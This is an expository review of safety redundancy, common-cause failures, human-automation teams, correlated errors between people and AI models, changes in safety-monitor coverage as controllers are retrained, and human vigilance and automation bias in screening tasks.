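Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because different devices make a plant more complex and give maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes. Diversity also doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. A flock of large birds can damage two engines of quite different design if both teams designed for small birds. Diverse designs can still fail together because some situations are hard for all of them. In experiments Downer cites, they did so less often than identical designs but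 more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

### Whether anyone can establish independence in advance

Downer's main argument is about what engineers can know before an accident. American regulators demand that safety-critical parts of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. No laboratory can run a test that long. Redundancy appears to solve the problem, because an engineer can test two parts to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities. Two parts that each fail once in 10,000 uses seem to fail together once in 100 million.

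Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities requires the parts to fail independently, so somebody has to show that they do. Testing them together as one system would show this, but the test would have to be as long as the one the engineer was trying to avoid. Assigning the parts to separate design teams doesn't guarantee independence, because teams with similar training, working from the same specification, may arrive at similar designs. If the teams are told to make their designs differ, someone has to decide which differences matter, and that person may overlook a shared cause of failure such as volcanic ash.

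Downer concludes that redundancy not only makes systems safer but also lets engineers and regulators express reliability in numbers that no test could produce. He does not deny that redundancy and diversity improve safety, or that aircraft generally prove as safe as regulators predict. He credits the accuracy of those predictions mainly to experience, because regulators insist that new aircraft closely resemble old ones with long service records. Industries without such records have to rely more on calculated reliability.

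He also describes how giving a decision to a person can hide a gap in the reliability calculation. If two computers disagree, something has to decide which one has failed. A device that does this becomes a single point of failure, and the manufacturer must prove its reliability. If a pilot decides instead, the manufacturer can leave that step out of its proof because the regulator assesses flight crews separately, but the aircraft is not necessarily safer.

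Engineers who work on dependent failures accept that independence is rarely perfect, but they think they can find, bound and reduce the dependence. In *Redundancy Killers*, Yellman (1998) asks designers to look for two physical routes to dependence, cascades and shared external events, and offers methods for estimating how much each degrades safety. Engineers use the beta-factor model to quantify the remaining dependence, and they lower it through separation, diversity and simpler designs.

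Data from American nuclear plants suggest that failures from a shared cause can be reduced. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.8 common cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Events that disabled every device in a group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. These are counts, not rates, and they do not show which measures caused the decline, but a tenfold fall makes it unlikely that dependence is beyond anyone's control.

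The improvement has made the remaining dependence harder to measure, and Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become more difficult as the events become rarer. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, reports in its *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (2026) that when analysts divide the few recent events by cause, their prior assumptions dominate the result. The cause still matters, because in the values that Ma and colleagues use as a starting point, failures with environmental causes are two to three times as likely to be shared as failures in general.

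The engineers' reply holds up better for modest reliability claims than for extreme ones. If two layers each fail on 1 demand in 100, even the highest *β* in the Norwegian study, 20%, means they fail together on about 1 demand in 480. An engineer who promises no better than 1 in 400 therefore has a reasonable case, at least for causes like corrosion and poor maintenance that recur often enough to leave a record. For the two parts that supposedly fail together once in 100 million uses, the true figure stays within a factor of two only if shared causes account for no more than one failure in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 recorded failures, none of them from a shared cause. The Norwegian study had 795 dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics had missed. Downer is right at this level, and the figure reflects an assumption about independence more than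 a measurement.

### When an added layer reduces safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra layers can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when the United States was adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, he warned that more guards might reduce security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes Sagan's three mechanisms: common faults, shirking, and overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because the system seems safer.

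A backup can itself introduce a common fault. Each additional guard, for example, is another chance of hiring an insider who helps the attackers. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells Sagan's Cold War example of the American early warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, commanders needed to know whether an attack had destroyed it or only the communications had failed, so the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, the United States would have lost its main source of information and the backup at the same time, and might have responded to an attack that had not happened.

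Shirking occurs when people do less because they expect someone else to do the job. In August 2007, an American B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana while its pilots believed the missiles had conventional warheads. In *On the Brink*, a review of a book on nuclear accidents in The American Scholar, Sagan writes that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed somebody else would. The plane stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

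Downer sees the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of overcompensation. NASA had long known that the O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets were a problem, but each had a second ring behind it, and no failure had ever breached both rings. The backup made it easier to keep flying with a primary seal known to be weak.

Whether such effects outweigh the benefit of another layer depends on their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworks Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time, five succeed 56% of the time and six never do. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The success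 rate then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, the success rate approaches 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards.

Bunn also describes benefits that Sagan leaves out. A larger force can require two people for every critical task, which makes an insider's work harder, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) likewise argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three mechanisms, insider threats made security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and worsened the insider problem. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to insiders but did not reverse the benefit of extra guards. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, and its results depend on how strong Ghaffarzadegan had to assume each mechanism was.

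Bunn knew of no public data on how strong these effects are in real guard forces. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, but guards know when a mock attack is under way and probably shirk least then.

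## How automation decides which hazards reach the person

Two safety layers can both work properly and share no power supply, cable or technician, yet a rare hazard may still reach only one of them. Automation filters hazards before they reach the person, so improving it changes both how many get through and what kind.

### Adding up accidents by class of hazard

Suppose an engineer sorts a plant's hazards into classes, so that all the hazards in one class are about equally hard to stop. The automation acts first, and the person handles whatever gets past it. The accident rate is then

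accidents per year = Σ *f*(*i*) × *a*(*i*) × *h*(*i*)

Here *f*(*i*) is the number of class *i* hazards in a year, *a*(*i*) is the share of them that the automation misses, and *h*(*i*) is the share of those missed hazards that the person also misses. If the automation cannot detect a class, *a*(*i*) is 1 and the person is the only working barrier.

In a hypothetical plant, class A hazards arise 1,000 times a year. The automation misses 1 in 10,000 of them, and the person misses 10% of the hazards that get past it. Class B hazards arise on average once every ten years. The automation misses all of them, and the person misses half.

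| | Class A accidents a year | Class B accidents a year | Total | Hazards reaching the person a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Automation ten times better on class A | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.11 |
| The same, but the person misses 60% of class B | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.061 | 0.11 |

As built, the automation stops 99.98% of all hazards, and the plant has an accident about every 17 years, or 0.06 a year. Five out of six accidents come from class B. Making the automation ten times better on class A would lower the rate only to 0.051, and perfect automation on class A would lower it only to 0.05. A cruder device that stopped just half of the class B hazards would lower it to 0.035, although it would stop a hazard only once in 20 years.

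The better automation also leaves the person with less practice, because a hazard now reaches them every nine years instead of every five. If having less practice raises their miss rate on class B hazards from 50% to 60%, the plant has 0.061 accidents a year, slightly more than it had with the old automation. Any miss rate above 59% cancels the benefit.

Even if the person's skill stays the same, their record gets worse when the automation improves. They miss 30% of the hazards that reach them before the improvement and 46% afterwards, because most of the easier ones no longer reach them. A manager who looked only at this record might conclude that the person had become careless.

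Class B, the residual class, makes up about 1 in 10,000 of the plant's hazards, but half of those that reach the person before the improvement and ten out of eleven after it. Automation can miss a class of hazards for several reasons. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) discusses software that helps doctors find breast cancer on X-rays. The software may miss a kind of tumour because of a programming mistake, because of the limits of pattern recognition, or because its designers accepted more misses of that kind to avoid false alarms elsewhere. A test against the specification would not reveal the designers' choice as a fault, since the software does what they intended.

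### What an accident-free record can show

If accidents happen at random at the plant's original rate, the plant has a 55% chance of going ten years without one. In those ten years, the automation and the person together deal with about 10,000 class A hazards, which is good evidence of how well they handle that class. But there is a 37% chance that no class B hazard arises in that time.

Ten years without a class B accident is therefore only weak evidence that the operator can stop class B hazards, because an operator who never stopped any would still have that record 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that class B hazards cause less than one accident a century, the plant would need about 300 years without such an accident. Recording the hazards that the operator caught would help, but ten years of records would include only about one from class B.

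Testing runs into the same shortage. Random tests can give strong evidence for a PFD down to about 1 in 10,000, provided the test cases arise with the same probabilities as in real operation (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). For this plant, 10,000 such cases would include one from class B on average. Realistic proportions are right for estimating the overall PFD, but they provide almost no evidence about the class that causes most of the accidents.

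### When the same cases are hard for both layers

Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates gives the wrong combined rate here, even though neither layer can disable the other. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out when such versions would fail independently.

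Imagine everyone who could write the program. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of these programmers whose version would fail on it. Two randomly chosen versions both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use,

*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The term (E[*θ*])² is the product of the average failure rates. The variance Var(*θ*) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. Separately written versions therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never communicate.

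Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. In another of their invented cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and each remaining input causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 4 times in 100 million. Their formula gives about 6 in a million, nearly 150 times as many.

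Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In 1984 the researchers ran all the versions on a million test cases. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the cases, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently.

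Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, more than one tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Shared mistakes appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others. They caution that their result covers one program and may not extend to others.

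Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, *θ*A or *θ*B. In the notation of Littlewood and Rushby,

*P*(both fail) = PFD(A) × PFD(B) + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent versions would.

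The same formula applies to the plant. The automation misses 2 in 10,000 of all hazards. The person would miss 10% if tested on all hazards, because nearly all hazards belong to class A. Multiplying these averages predicts 0.02 accidents a year, a third of the true 0.06. The covariance accounts for the other 0.04. If the person caught every class B hazard, the covariance would be negative and the true rate would be 0.01, half of what multiplication predicts.

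The value of a person behind automation depends on whether the hazards that defeat the automation are also hard for the person. Some are easy. Somebody walking past a fuel tank, for example, may smell a leak that the float switch misses. Other hazards are hard for both, perhaps because the evidence is faint. A hazard that no engineer foresaw may have neither a sensor to detect it nor a procedure for the operator to follow.

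Recent data confirm that the same cases are often hard for different judges, at least when the judges are of the same kind. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, used existing records of people labelling photographs, naming the emotions that actors portrayed in video clips and forecasting world events. Three people were all wrong about a photograph 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and 2.7 times as often for the clips and the forecasts.

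They also tested AI models on a task based on the card game Hanabi, in which each model had to infer how a teammate interpreted hints. When there was evidence to go on, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. But the chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong fell only from 16% for GPT-5.4-mini to 9% for Opus. If the copies of Opus had made errors independently, it would have fallen to 0.15%. Opus's copies shared most of the errors it still made. A mixed team drawn from four Claude models did slightly better than copies of Opus, with all three members wrong 7.5% of the time, although its members were less accurate on average. Beaumaster and Schrater did not pair people with AI models, so their data don't show how far people and models find the same cases difficult.

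### A doctor and a machine reading the same X-ray

Strigini and colleagues modelled such a pair. The machine marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a doctor, called the reader, looks at the marks and the original film and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. For patients with cancer, not recalling them is a failure.

At first sight the machine and the reader are two parallel layers for noticing a tumour, since either can spot it. The researchers considered this model and rejected it. A reader may not notice and judge in two separate steps, and the machine's marks may influence the judgement. They instead let the reader's failure rate depend on whether the machine has succeeded:

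*P*(failure) = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*s*(*x*) × (1 − *m*(*x*)) + *u*(*x*) × *m*(*x*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of cases in class *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the machine's miss rate in that class. The reader's miss rate is *s*(*x*) when the machine has marked the relevant features and *u*(*x*) when it has not. In the plant, *s* was zero because successful automation ended the hazard without a person's help. The cancer software can only mark a tumour, which the reader may still dismiss, so *s* can be above zero.

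Their numbers are illustrative, though they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

| Class of case | Share in clinical use | Machine misses | Reader misses after a machine success | Reader misses after a machine miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Together, the reader and the machine miss 18.9% of cancers. If designers cut the machine's miss rate on easy cases tenfold, from 7% to 0.7%, the combined miss rate falls only to 18.7%. The same tenfold improvement on difficult cases instead lowers it to 17.1%, even though only one case in ten is difficult.

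The difference between the reader's two miss rates, *u* − *s*, explains this. On easy cases it is 4 percentage points, so the reader usually finds the tumour with or without the machine's marks. On difficult cases it is 50 points. Strigini and colleagues call this difference an importance index and show that its covariance with the machine's miss rate adds to the combined failures. A designer who improves only the machine's average miss rate may therefore improve it on cases where the reader needs little help. Even a machine that never missed a tumour would leave the combined miss rate at 16.6%, because the reader would still dismiss some of its marks.

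The researchers point out a weakness in the importance index. A class labelled "difficult" may contain easier cases on which both the reader and the machine succeed, and harder ones on which both fail. The index would then be high even if the reader ignored the machine completely, and improving the machine would achieve nothing. Only finer classes and more data could show whether a high index reflects the machine's influence on the reader or differences in difficulty within the class.

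The combined miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. With 20% difficult cases, as in the imagined trial, it is 23.5% instead of 18.9%, even though the machine and reader are the same. Real trials of cancer software also use an unusual mix, because cancers make up less than 1% of the screened population and a trial with realistic proportions would take too long. Anyone who applies a trial's result to a clinic has to reweight it by class, and the reader may also behave differently when cancers are rare.

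### When a safer controller weakens its monitor

In the plant, better automation caused more accidents only because the person's skill declined. A second layer whose abilities stay the same can also become less effective if the hazards that reach it change. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car.

A neural network controller drove the car using a camera. A separate safety monitor, which used conventional software and did not learn, watched for obstacles with a laser scanner and could apply the emergency brakes. Engineers often justify this arrangement by estimating the accident rate. They multiply the rate at which the controller creates hazards by the share of hazards the monitor misses, which they measure separately. This requires far less testing than measuring the accident rate of the complete car,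 but it assumes that the monitor misses the same share of hazards when the controller changes.

The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. They let the controller drive alone until it crashed or reached its destination. Then they replayed the trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. Coverage was the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented.

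The two safest controllers were those from stages 2 and 5.

| Traffic | Controller's crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor's coverage | Car's crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
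| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the stage 5 controller was safer than the stage 2 controller when it drove alone, but the complete car crashed more often at stage 5. With twice as many vehicles, the controller's own crashes fell by 26% from stage 2 to stage 5, while the complete car's crashes rose by 18%. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the complete car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre at stage 5. A prediction using the stage 2 coverage would have been 0.107, or 39% too low.

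The monitor had not changed, so some kinds of crash that it handled poorly must have become more frequent. A neural network that learns to avoid one kind of crash may become worse at avoiding another. In the class-by-class formula, the upgrade to the plant's automation lowered *a* for class A and did not change it for class B, so with constant human skill the upgrade could only help. Retraining a network, however, can change the miss rates of all classes at once, raising or lowering each.

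Terrosi and colleagues claim only that this reversal can happen, and their study shows that it can. Their car was immature and crashed every few kilometres, they followed a single course of training, and their monitor could prevent accidents but not cause them. Each rate is based on at most 600 trips, so chance could explain the 4% rise in default traffic. The rise at all four levels is better evidence. The complete car still became much safer from stage 1 to stage 5, with crashes in default traffic falling from 0.228 to 0.125 per kilometre. Adding the monitor also made every version of the car safer than the controller alone.

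A later experiment with a simulated robot arm found the loss of coverage but not the rise in undetected failures. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained the arm to place a cube in a tray. An AI model used images from a fixed camera to judge whether the arm had succeeded. This model never changed and did not influence the training, which used the simulator's own record of success.

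Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. One kind of failure was the "hover", in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly accepted 31.1% of the untrained arm's hovers as successes, and 50.0% of the trained arm's. The rate rose largely because a larger share of the hovers that remained after training were below the tray's rim, where the tray could hide the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it, where the gap was obvious.

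The trained arm was nevertheless much safer overall, because it hovered so rarely that the hovers the judge missed fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. Learning from success did not account for all of the loss of coverage. When the researchers updated the arm's settings from all its attempts, good and bad, its success rate did not improve, but the judge's misses still rose to 41.4% of hovers. This suggests that part of the effect came from how they represented the arm's movements. The main result comes from one task, one judge, one camera position and only 175 hovers by the trained arm.

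Both experiments support remeasuring a monitor's coverage after each change to the system it monitors. Only the car experiment showed the complete system becoming less safe, so the evidence for that is weaker. It happens when the monitor's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the controller's failures fall. In default traffic, the controller's crashes fell by a factor of 1.72 between stages 2 and 5, while the share that the monitor missed rose by a factor of 1.79, so the car became slightly less safe. For the robot arm, hovers fell about ninefold, while the judge's miss rate rose by a factor of only 1.6.

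### AI as a second checker beside a person

The same arithmetic can favour having an imperfect AI check a person's work. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that a model that scores below a safety threshold when tested alone can still be useful if it checks the work of a person who also makes mistakes. He is responding to LabSafety Bench, a test of whether models can identify laboratory hazards, whose creators judged models unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70%.

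Radpour calculates that if a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, both miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the researcher is tired and spots only half, both miss 15%. These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Radpour expects them to be only weakly correlated because people miss hazards through fatigue, tunnel vision and habit, none of which affects a language model in the same way. He also cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support.

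Radpour's reasoning is strongest for lapses, such as when a researcher knows that a solvent is flammable but forgets to move it away from a heater. Any reminder can help in that case, and an AI that never tires may well provide it. But Eckhardt and Lee's result applies even if the two checkers have entirely different lapses, because it depends only on some hazards being harder than others for both. Radpour gives no measurements of how strongly human and AI errors correlate on laboratory hazards.

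A hypothetical breakdown of these averages shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of laboratory hazards are ordinary and 20% are subtle. The researcher misses 10% of the ordinary hazards and 60% of the subtle ones, which averages 20%. The AI misses 20% and 70%, which averages 30%. Even if their errors are independent within each class, both miss 10% of all hazards, rather than the 6% found by multiplying their averages. If the AI instead misses every subtle hazard and 12.5% of the ordinary ones, its average is still 30%, but the share that both miss rises to 13%.

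Even in this last case the AI is worth having, because the researcher alone would miss 20%. But all of the benefit comes from ordinary hazards. Only the researcher can stop the subtle ones, and he or she still misses 60% of them. The pair would be redundant against ordinary hazards but only pseudo-redundant against subtle ones, and a single average score for the AI would not show the difference.

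Others who model human-AI teams treat independence as a special case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes it as an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the AI sees the other's output before deciding. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) finds the assumption most plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are sparse and resemble random noise. These are also the cases where a second checker is least needed. The assumption breaks down if the person and the AI tend to fail on the same groups of cases or are misled by the same flaws in an image.

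Once the person sees the AI's answer, their own answer also comes to depend on it. Radpour acknowledges this and calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous situation, but he expects it to matter less when the AI only advises or audits. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which advice can do harm even without uncritical deference. If the person and the AI rely on much of the same information and the person overlooks this, the person counts the same evidence twice, and a stronger AI can then make the person's decisions less accurate.

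Experiments on how often people follow bad advice are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to review court cases that one side had won because the other did not respond. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

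Each quiz team had two AIs, and when both gave the same wrong answer, the teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time. People reasonably treat agreement as a sign of reliability, which it is if the AIs err independently. If the same question is hard for both, a second AI adds little new evidence but makes a wrong answer more persuasive. Showing an operator two AI checks that agree could weaken the operator's judgement in the same way on hazards where the operator is the only safety layer left.

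## How well people perform as the last barrier against rare events

When automation cannot stop a hazard, people have to deal with it, and years of working alongside automation have changed them. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of process plants, gave the classic account of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave operators the tasks that nobody could think how to automate. Operators can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for any of them.

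Operators usually still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought the monitoring was close to impossible. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. The controller works faster and uses more variables than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Some companies make operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

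Operators need skill and up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state to take over from automation, and monitoring doesn't develop either. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her paper argues from earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Other researchers have separately measured several of the mechanisms she describes.

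### Attention during a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detections fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

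Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates a watcher's sensitivity from the criterion, meaning how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting something. Sensitivity is

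*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of real signals that the person reports, *F* is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a watcher becomes more reluctant to report anything, *H* and *F* both fall but *d*′ stays the same. Klein and Feltmate conclude that the criterion often becomes stricter during a watch. They think sensitivity sometimes falls too, but that some measured falls are artefacts, for example because the watcher stopped looking for a while.

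One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people at first expect too many signals, then gradually adjust until they report signals about as often as they occur. If so, an operator who has seen no real emergency in ten years would need very strong evidence to report one.

Bainbridge relied on Mackworth when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour if little happens. A 10% loss does not justify so strong a claim. On the other hand, the typical decline curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from experiments with about 30 signals an hour, whereas a control room may go years without one. Operators also have telephone calls and other duties that interrupt the watch, and Mackworth's results suggest that such interruptions help. The experiments show that attention fades and what restores it, but they do not give a miss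 rate for a real control room.

### Targets that hardly ever appear

Rare targets are easy to miss even when people can look for as long as they like. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport screeners show the same effect, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

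Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists in a working breast screening clinic. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

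False alarms occurred in 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although the difference could be due to chance. A stricter criterion would produce fewer false alarms and more misses, but it may not fully explain the results. The laboratory rates give a *d*′ of about 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, cutting false alarms to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%. The clinic's miss rate was 30%, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.4, so the radiologists may also have become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This estimate is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases.

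Inattention could account for the rest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with rare targets. The study relied on people's own reports of mind wandering, and a target on one screen in ten is much more common than an industrial emergency.

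The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. A false alarm in the laboratory affected no patient, which may have made the radiologists readier to give one. The study had to use a laboratory for the higher cancer rate, because radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

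The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

People check automation less carefully once they have seen it work well, a tendency that researchers call complacency. The researchers whose 2003 mathematical model described a doctor and a machine reading the same X-ray also studied real readers. They began with data from a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without computer prompts. On average the prompts made no significant difference, but the computer missed too few cancers to show how readers behave when it fails.

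Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new sets of X-rays for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty showed cancer, which the computer had missed in 20. Twenty readers who had taken part in an earlier trial judged the new sets with the computer's prompts and recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer. To find out whether the cases were difficult in themselves, the researchers gave the same sets to 19 other readers without prompts, who recalled 68%.

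| What the computer did with the cancer | Number of cancers | Recall rate with prompts | Recall rate without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The gap is largest for the cancers on which the computer gave no prompt at all. Excluding six of the 30 cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without them recalled 54%. Differences between the readers may explain part of this gap. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after the first had done so badly.

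The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked film. In the original trial, each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked healthy patients, so most unmarked films were healthy. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Some readers seem not to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the computer had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier. Alberdi and colleagues accept that taking reassurance from the absence of a mark may be rational on the whole. But it is harmful when the computer misses a cancer, because the reader is then the only working barrier.

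Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial, in which every reader had judged every case with and without prompts, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them without prompts, and the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases. For the 44 less discriminating readers, prompts raised the recall rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. For the six most discriminating readers, prompts lowered the recall rate on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90. Neither effect was visible in the trial's average. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, so the loss among only six readers needs confirmation.

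Recent experiments with AI advice find larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

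Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, the loss on the affected ones was about 28 percentage points.

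Neither study compared wrong advice with no advice, so some of the difference may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. The older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues is more informative on this point because it included a group without prompts.

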